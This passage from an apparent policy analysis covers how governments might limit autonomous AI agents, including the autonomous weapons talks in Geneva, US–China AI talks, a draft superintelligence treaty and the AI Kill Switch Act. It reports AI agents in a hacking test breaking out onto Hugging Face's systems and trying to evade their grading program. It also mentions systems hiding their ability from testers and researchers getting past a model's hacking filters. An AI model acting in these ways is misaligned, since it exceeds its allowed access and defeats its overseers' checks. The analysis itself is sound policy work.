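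Three Mile Island is a closer match in the amount of visible harm. A reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread what the plant was doing. The accident released little radiation, and nobody has confirmed a death from it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept similar reactors shut until their owners made changes, and it issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. The accident doesn't explain the whole decline of American nuclear power, because utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years.

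An accident can therefore lead to strict rules even if nobody dies. But the Commission already licensed every reactor in the country and did not need a vote in Congress to tighten its conditions. The industry also founded a body to police itself in December 1979, much as the AI companies signed the Accord. That body worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, while the Accord's auditors will have no regulator with that power to back them.

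Of these cases, the Boeing 737 MAX is the machine most like a self-directed one. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered the software on a Lion Air flight. The pilots could not overcome it, and 189 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault.

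In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed. The United States was among the last to act, and President Trump announced the grounding himself. After the first crash, the FAA knew who the victims and the manufacturer were and had full power to ground the aircraft, but it waited until the second. Congress took far longer to pass the statute, which was part of a large spending bill and tightened control over the Boeing employees who had been certifying the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

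AI regulation has a similar weakness, because officials depend on developers to test their own models. An aircraft is easier to stop than an AI agent, though, because it has a registration number and has to land, while an agent may be running on servers that no authority knows about. Trump's part in the grounding is also a reason not to infer too much from his present opposition to AI rules, since a president who dislikes regulating an industry may still halt one of its products once people have died.

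In the quickest cases, officials used powers they already held, as with the pauses in share trading after the Flash Crash. New statutes took between ten months and two years, even when incidents had hundreds or thousands of victims.

### Five months after the breach

By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. The nuclear rule and the aircraft law each took more than three times as long, so the lack of a federal statute does not yet show that people who expect one are wrong. The year does confirm the weaker claim that a visible failure can quickly bring bills, an inquiry and promises from companies without bringing a binding federal limit on what agents may do.

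The conditions for a stronger response were only partly present. Hugging Face was a clear victim, but it is a technology company, and few voters can imagine being in its position. The Medicare portal breach was closer to ordinary people's lives, but it happened in a country whose voters have no say in American law. OpenAI had admitted its role, yet talk of "rogue" agents made it easier to blame the machines. Congress also had too many proposals. Legislators in 1962 amended one main bill, whereas in 2026 they had at least half a dozen and still disagreed about whether federal law should displace state law.

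The lack of legal authority probably mattered most. In June, the Commerce Department had to rely on an export-control law to act against Anthropic's models, and after the breach no agency had an obvious power to act against OpenAI's.

Chip exports offer a comparison from the same autumn. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links with China broke on 29 October. By 16 November, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and members of Congress from both parties were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Officials may have been working on the rule before the scandal. Commerce already controlled chip exports, members of Congress had several bills ready, and the restrictions fell mainly on a foreign rival. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For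 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also singles out chip exports as an area where the outgoing Congress might act, and calls the scope and timing of other AI laws uncertain under divided government.

We can't tell from 2026 how Congress would respond if an agent killed people, because none of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. We also can't separate the effect of the breach from the effects of Coxon's resignation, the elections or the developers' own warnings. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate future malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on its response.

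Campaigners are more hopeful than the record alone justifies. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in a story carried by WPXI that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because several states had started passing laws aggressively. Phil Aroneanu, who leads a campaign to halt frontier AI development, expects the case for leaving AI unregulated to collapse suddenly once politicians stop believing it. Divided government could still delay legislation, since Trump can veto any bill the new majority passes.

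A law passed at the usual speed may also come too late to fit the machines. If Congress takes as long after the Hugging Face breach as it did after the second 737 MAX crash, it will pass a statute in spring 2028. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate in one news report, they will double about six times before then, from a week of human work to more than a year. Aircraft, by contrast, changed very little between the crash and the law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar point when he said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in arguing against a three-year bar on state action (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

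### What forecasters expected

Even just after the breach, forecasters thought a binding federal rule was unlikely. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 21% chance for 2026, from 820 forecasters. Under the terms, which Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces, a law or executive order must put at least one new safety requirement, such as a risk assessment or incident reporting, on a private developer or user of AI because of the model's general capability. Neither the Accord nor Executive Order 14434 would count. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had the same question at 26% in May, before any of the summer's disclosures.

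A market on the exchange Kalshi is more closely related to self-direction. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed it at 32% on 15 March. The market resolves to "yes" if a bill restricting products that use large language models becomes law by 1 January 2027. The bill could forbid their creation, limit how companies train them, or bar certain uses, such as "performing actions on the web". A law that stopped the computing-bill agent from opening accounts would qualify, but so would a ban on chatbots in one kind of customer service, so 32% is a generous estimate of the chance of a serious limit on agents.

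Another Metaculus question is whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks on AI models by 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed the forecast at 35% in August 2025, and its *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) showed it at 25% that November. Both figures predate the breach and the Democratic victories, so they may now be too low. Before those events, sceptical forecasts had done well. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 1% chance of a substantive federal AI law by the end of that year, and none passed.

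Some of the longer-range prices are hard to reconcile. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed a 49% chance that the United States would require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028, but only a 16% chance of a regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027. Metaculus had given a 25% chance to the safety checks, which are a much lighter requirement than a licence. Manifold's closest listed forecast to a pause was a 24% chance that the United States would ban AI research by the end of 2037. The listing showed no terms for that question, so traders might have been betting on anything from a short moratorium on large training runs to a permanent ban.

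## Will rival states accept a common limit?

In the earlier example of firms selling agents, a large enough fine made Alder and Birch cautious but could not apply to Cedar, the foreign competitor. Only an agreement between governments could bind all three. Governments have been trying to reach one on autonomous weapons since 2013. These talks are the longest test so far of whether rival states will agree by treaty to limit what machines may do.

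### From a call for a pause to a list of elements

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Separate protocols set its rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A limit on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol.

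In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked every country to stop developing machines that could select and kill people until governments had agreed on rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is mostly a forum for diplomats. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but add no new prohibitions.

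CCW members meet every five years for a Review Conference, where they can start work on a new protocol. In 2021 they could not agree to do so. Two years later they gave the expert group the more modest job of writing down the "elements" of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group finished in time for the next Review Conference, in November 2026. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that the group reached consensus on the elements but did not settle their legal force. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026) that the elements could be the basis for a protocol and that states should negotiate it within one year.

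### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Israel's Harpy, a drone on sale since the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source without anyone approving that particular target. A commander might send it for half an hour over a stretch of desert where only enemy air defences use radar. Suppose instead that an army equips a similar drone with software that looks for armed men, and leaves it over a town all day.

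Most supporters of a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit those that directly target people and those that behave unpredictably, Anews reports. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and length of an attack, and use near civilians. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban any autonomous weapon that people can't meaningfully control.

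The regulated part would work much like the limits on trading programs, while the prohibited part would go further than any general AI law in force.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Review Conference opened on 16 November. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members, so supporters would probably have won a vote easily. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member's objection defeats a proposal.

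Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty but failed to get consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russia seems to have resisted hardest. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled, and that negotiators spent much of the last night arguing over a few words, finishing after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

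The states agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and any state that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse again.

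Support outside the CCW looks even broader. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The number is higher than 98 partly because the General Assembly has more members. A state can also vote for "an instrument" while hoping it will be voluntary, so the 98 are a better guide to how many governments want new law.

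Those governments could negotiate outside the CCW. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines took a similar route. The CCW adopted only weak restrictions in 1996, so the next year Canada and its allies negotiated a separate treaty that banned the mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they want mines to defend themselves against Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might discourage some exports and make the weapons less respectable, but its members would still face rivals that had not accepted its limits.

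### Why some governments refuse

Governments that resist a treaty say that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. But someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, which makes it hard to judge whether the harm to civilians will be disproportionate. New rules could specify how much a commander must know before launching, which the existing duties don't.

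American diplomats have also argued that autonomy can spare civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate. That may be true of some weapons, but it is an argument against banning every autonomous weapon, which the two-part approach wouldn't do.

In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that learn to do more than people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and give up almost nothing.

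Radio jamming probably explains more of the resistance than any legal argument does. In Ukraine, both armies jam the signals between drones and their pilots. A drone that can complete an attack after losing its signal is much more useful than one that can't, and a rule that a person must approve every strike would make drones useless wherever the enemy was jamming. Even so, Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine may expect a protocol to let a pilot choose the target before the signal fails.

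### What American policy requires

American officials can cite their own rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a commander who understands a radar-hunting drone and chooses where and when to launch it may have exercised enough judgment.

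Under the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials check that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for instructions. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, where a person would often react too slowly. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

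Under the directive, the Pentagon in effect grants licences to itself. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but must notify the defense committees of any change. A treaty would be much harder to change, which is one reason other states might want one and the Pentagon might not.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon also refused to accept an American company's limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

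When the negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In February, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label officials had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Military contractors then had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company from military contracts.

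PJ Media's opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the courts were applying different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a government system, while the other covers anyone able to disrupt one. The majority of the appeals court accepted that Claude's restrictions might make it fail in a lawful mission. On this reasoning, a company can become a security risk by openly refusing to let its model select targets.

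The Pentagon's stated objection was to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do, so the dispute doesn't prove that it planned to have Claude choose whom to kill. But American law doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons, and the directive allows them after review, so "any lawful purpose" includes them. Anthropic argued only that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without people, and better models might meet that objection. The government has its own policy on human judgment and doesn't want anyone else to be able to enforce one, which is much the same position it has taken towards other states in Geneva.

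### Why blinding lasers were easier

CCW members have banned a new weapon before. At their first Review Conference, in October 1995, they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. They needed consensus then too, so the consensus rule can't fully explain what happened in 2026.

The ban came just before armies began to use such lasers widely. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable one that year, and the US Army was close to buying its own. The Pentagon had opposed a ban and changed its policy only weeks before the conference, after campaigning by Human Rights Watch and others.

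Armies lost little when states agreed to ban blinding lasers. They had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and no government wanted thousands of its own veterans to come home blind. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind, so armies could keep the ones they valued most, which measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle enemy sensors. Using those lasers remains lawful even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident.

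Autonomy is much harder to give up, because it is a feature of many weapons and becomes more useful as jamming spreads. It is also harder to define by a weapon's design, since a change of settings may allow a drone that needs approval to attack without it. A ban would also come after wide use, because armies have relied on automatic missile defences for decades.

The nearest equivalent to the laser protocol would be a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people. It would still allow missile defences and radar-hunting drones, and it would rest on the same kind of revulsion. It looks more achievable than a general treaty. But drones in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers every day, so armies might not consider even this ban a small sacrifice.

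### A promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on a limit in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It was probably an easy promise to make, because no president wants a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. It also does not cover the computers that warn leaders of an attack, although American warning computers produced the false alarm of 1980. A person could still make the final decision in a few minutes, based entirely on a machine's mistake.

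### Washington and Beijing on AI

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in general in Geneva in May 2024. 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reports, citing Chinese radio, that the two sides discussed AI's risks and that China complained about American restrictions on its AI sector. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, in Washington, they added a channel for each side to warn the other of serious AI incidents.

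The September agreement left most of the details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would tell each other. On 19 November, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said they were still expected to settle the details in the coming days.

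In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The United States has no such federal rule, though California has one and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The channel could therefore give Congress a practical reason to pass a federal rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful and thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

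The dialogue may also cover how companies build and test AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent had earlier named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject. Exchanging methods would not itself limit anyone, but governments would need a shared idea of what counts as a dangerous result before they could agree on how to respond to one.

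After Shenzhen, Bessent went further and said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. In the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader rule would restrict even a single drone that picks out a truck on a road, while the narrower one would allow an offensive with thousands of such drones as long as a general had ordered it.

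China's account was vaguer than either version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent alongside the state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". There may be no agreed text behind either account.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Less than two days later, the talks in Geneva ended without a commitment to binding rules. These events are consistent if the presidents agreed on a principle that each government would interpret for itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they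 expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The call by 22 leaders

Many other governments want something firmer. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal with 20 other leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting into real-world systems without permission and declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

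The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

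Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The appeal also doesn't ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The countries that signed are home to few of the leading laboratories, so they were mostly asking for limits on other countries' companies.

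They do have some power over those companies, because they can regulate what is sold to their citizens. The EU already does this, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the appeal. But signing an appeal is much easier than keeping a costly rule at home, and less than two months earlier the EU had postponed its requirement for a stop button.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the appeal but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. He also asked them to invest in verification hardware so that a later agreement could include both the United States and China. This order makes sense because neither government is likely to accept a burdensome limit if it can't tell whether the other is obeying.

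### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed draft of an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the group of participating states.

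The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, so today's leading developers could not train another model at their usual scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a facility open to monitoring. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

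Sixteen chips is a very low limit, but the speed of modern chips explains it. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, of which a developer might get 40% in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small laboratory would probably give up or attract attention first. A hundred thousand chips would reach 10^26 in a month.

MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The weapons talks suggest they are right, since states have not yet agreed to negotiate a binding limit on one kind of weapon, and this draft would make the two leading powers give up progress in a technology that both consider vital. Supporters can reply that the comparison is misleading because an autonomous weapon mainly threatens the enemy, while a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that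 built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to sign, just as no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, which suggests that he doesn't believe it yet.

### What inspectors could see

Even governments willing to accept a common limit would need to detect cheating, and some of the relevant facts are much easier to observe than others.

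| What inspectors must detect | What they could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large stocks of AI chips | Factory output, sales records, and the power supply and cooling of data centres | Chips bought before registration began, or smuggled and spread over small sites |
| A very large training run | Electricity use, links between chips, and records of what the chips do | The purpose of the computation, if the owner keeps the model secret |
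| AI systems improving their successors | Laboratory logs, and interviews with staff | Research by AI agents that looks like ordinary customer use |
| Better training methods | Publications and reports from whistleblowers | The work of a few researchers with a few chips |
| A machine acting without approval | Records of approvals, after the event | A change of settings |

Data centres are the easiest part of a common limit to check. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their cooling, would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. Only a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could begin by counting what leaves them. Production may not stay this concentrated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the American chips it may buy because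 it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors would need access to its factories to count the world's chips.

Research would be the hardest part to check. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^24 in four and a half years, which is within the MIRI draft's limit. This is why the draft would restrict research as well as chips. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret programme. Whistleblowers and interviews might expose some forbidden AI research, but a government that protected its researchers could hide a good deal of it.

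The measures for counting chips would not reveal how much a machine does on its own, because an agent that asks for approval before every step runs on the same chips as one that never asks. A treaty that limits computing power could hold back the most capable systems, but governments could still give existing systems as much autonomy as they liked.

Inspectors enforcing a limit on autonomous weapons couldn't tell by looking at a drone whether a person would approve its next attack. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command, and give an international body a short code computed from that record. The code would disclose nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If somebody alleged that a drone had attacked without approval,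 the army would have to hand over the record, and inspectors could check it against the code. An army could still fail to record an attack, so inspectors would need wreckage or witnesses to know which records to ask for.

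## Legal obstacles: definitions, powers and courts

A treaty that inspectors could enforce would still need national laws to implement it. Each law would have to specify which machines it covers and which officials may act against them, and then withstand challenges in court. A parliament that legislates after an accident, without a treaty, faces the same problems.

### Four ways to define the target

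Legislators can define the machines they want to limit by how much computing was used to train them, what they can do, what they have done, or how independently they act. Each definition covers some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones.

| Definition | Harmless systems it covers | Dangerous systems it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute or cost | A very large model that only answers questions | A small model with a company's payment card and nobody watching |
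| Capability | A brilliant system that asks before every step | A mediocre agent with far too much access, or a capable one that hides its ability from testers |
| Conduct | An agent that departs trivially from its instructions | Any system that hasn't done anything wrong yet |
| Measured agency | A persistent, independent program on a sealed computer | An obedient agent whose user tells it to do harm |

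A developer can count computing operations before training starts, and so know in advance whether a compute threshold applies. A threshold in dollars is less stable. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act covers 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. If rents halve, the same money buys twice as many operations, which doubles the effective threshold without a vote. Developers also need less computing each year for the same performance, so increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold.

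A definition based on capability tracks the danger more closely. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, takes this approach. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps. A test of hacking ability would miss an agent that is dangerous in some other way.

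A law based on conduct need not define AI autonomy. The same order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whatever model they use. But definitions of bad conduct can be very broad. In the AI Kill Switch Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system's pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The finance manager never intended the agent to open three accounts, so if the agent ran on a large enough model, its developer might have to report the unexpected invoice to the Department of Homeland Security.

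### Can a law measure autonomy?

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring independence directly, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking, and goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when blocked.

Their method uses probes, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers would train the probes on scenarios in which a model asks or doesn't ask, persists or gives up. For each dimension, one probe would score the model and another would supply a direction. Researchers would then push the model's internal activity in that direction until the score reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". Regulators could require testing,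 set lower maximum scores for agents in sensitive fields, and ban any agent that scored above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores.

The probes read a model's internal activity, so an agent would find it harder to fool them than to behave well during a test. But the paper presents a design without experimental results, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing across fields and types of agent. Regulators would also need access to every model's internals.

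Even with perfect probes for rigidity, independence and persistence, a legislature that set a single ceiling would have to decide how to combine the three scores. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should be persistent but not very independent, while a research assistant could be more independent. Suppose the infrastructure agent scores −0.5 for rigidity, −0.5 for independence and 0.8 for persistence, and the assistant scores −0.5, 0.6 and 0. The assistant has the higher total, 0.1 against −0.2, but the infrastructure agent has the highest single score. The choice between capping the total and capping the highest score could therefore decide which product became illegal. A separate ceiling for each score would avoid that choice, but each ceiling would need its own justification.

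Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, survey official and academic definitions of agentic AI and reject the idea of autonomy as a slider. They argue that autonomy comes from a change in how engineers build a system. A model that answers once has no agency, however advanced it is. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carrying out each action it proposes and feeding back the result. Even an older, smaller model is highly agentic in such a loop if it has permission to change a database.

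This goes a little too far, since an agent that must stop after three steps is clearly less autonomous than one that may run for a week. But Osmond and Jego are right that much of the risk lies outside the model, in its instructions, its permissions and the barriers that contain it. A legislature could regulate those directly, for instance by forbidding firms to give an agent a payment card without a spending limit. This rule would resemble the credit limits on trading programs, and a court could apply it without deciding how autonomous the agent was.

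### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover the Hugging Face breach?

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much depends on drafting. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays the concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The published text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had drafted it at least eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

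The bill applies only if the technology, the company and the incident all meet its definitions. The technology must be an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Both probably meet the cost threshold.

The bill covers a company only if it operates covered technology, offers "such technology" to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the unreleased model, so it had earned nothing. GPT-5.6 had only just gone on general release. If the bill treats each model as a separate technology, neither model brought OpenAI under the bill, and no new model could do so in its first calendar year.

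The government can reasonably reply that revenue from its older models could make OpenAI a covered company. The definition of the technology depends only on cost, so it would then include an unreleased model. Homeland Security could also remove the doubt, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of the company and the technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

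The bill's definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle, and the department has no similar power to update it. An incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, testers attack a system or provoke it into misbehaving to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so the company's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing.

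The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the agents left any such environment when they reached the open internet. OpenAI could then rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which might include a test whose controls had failed. The government's best argument is that the break-in happened on Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of anyone's test.

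The breach would also have to fit one of four descriptions: interference with an order to shut down, unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or loss of control. Nobody died, and no public account puts the damage near $100 million. Perez notes that the agents tried to evade the automated program that graded them, but a grading program may not be a monitoring mechanism. That leaves loss of control, whose definition repeats the exclusion for structured testing.

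As the bill stands, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the bill doesn't cover the incident most people associate with it. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that makes the law apply whenever a system gets into a computer outside the test.

### How Washington stopped two models in June

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence.

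Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

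After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* adds that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern.

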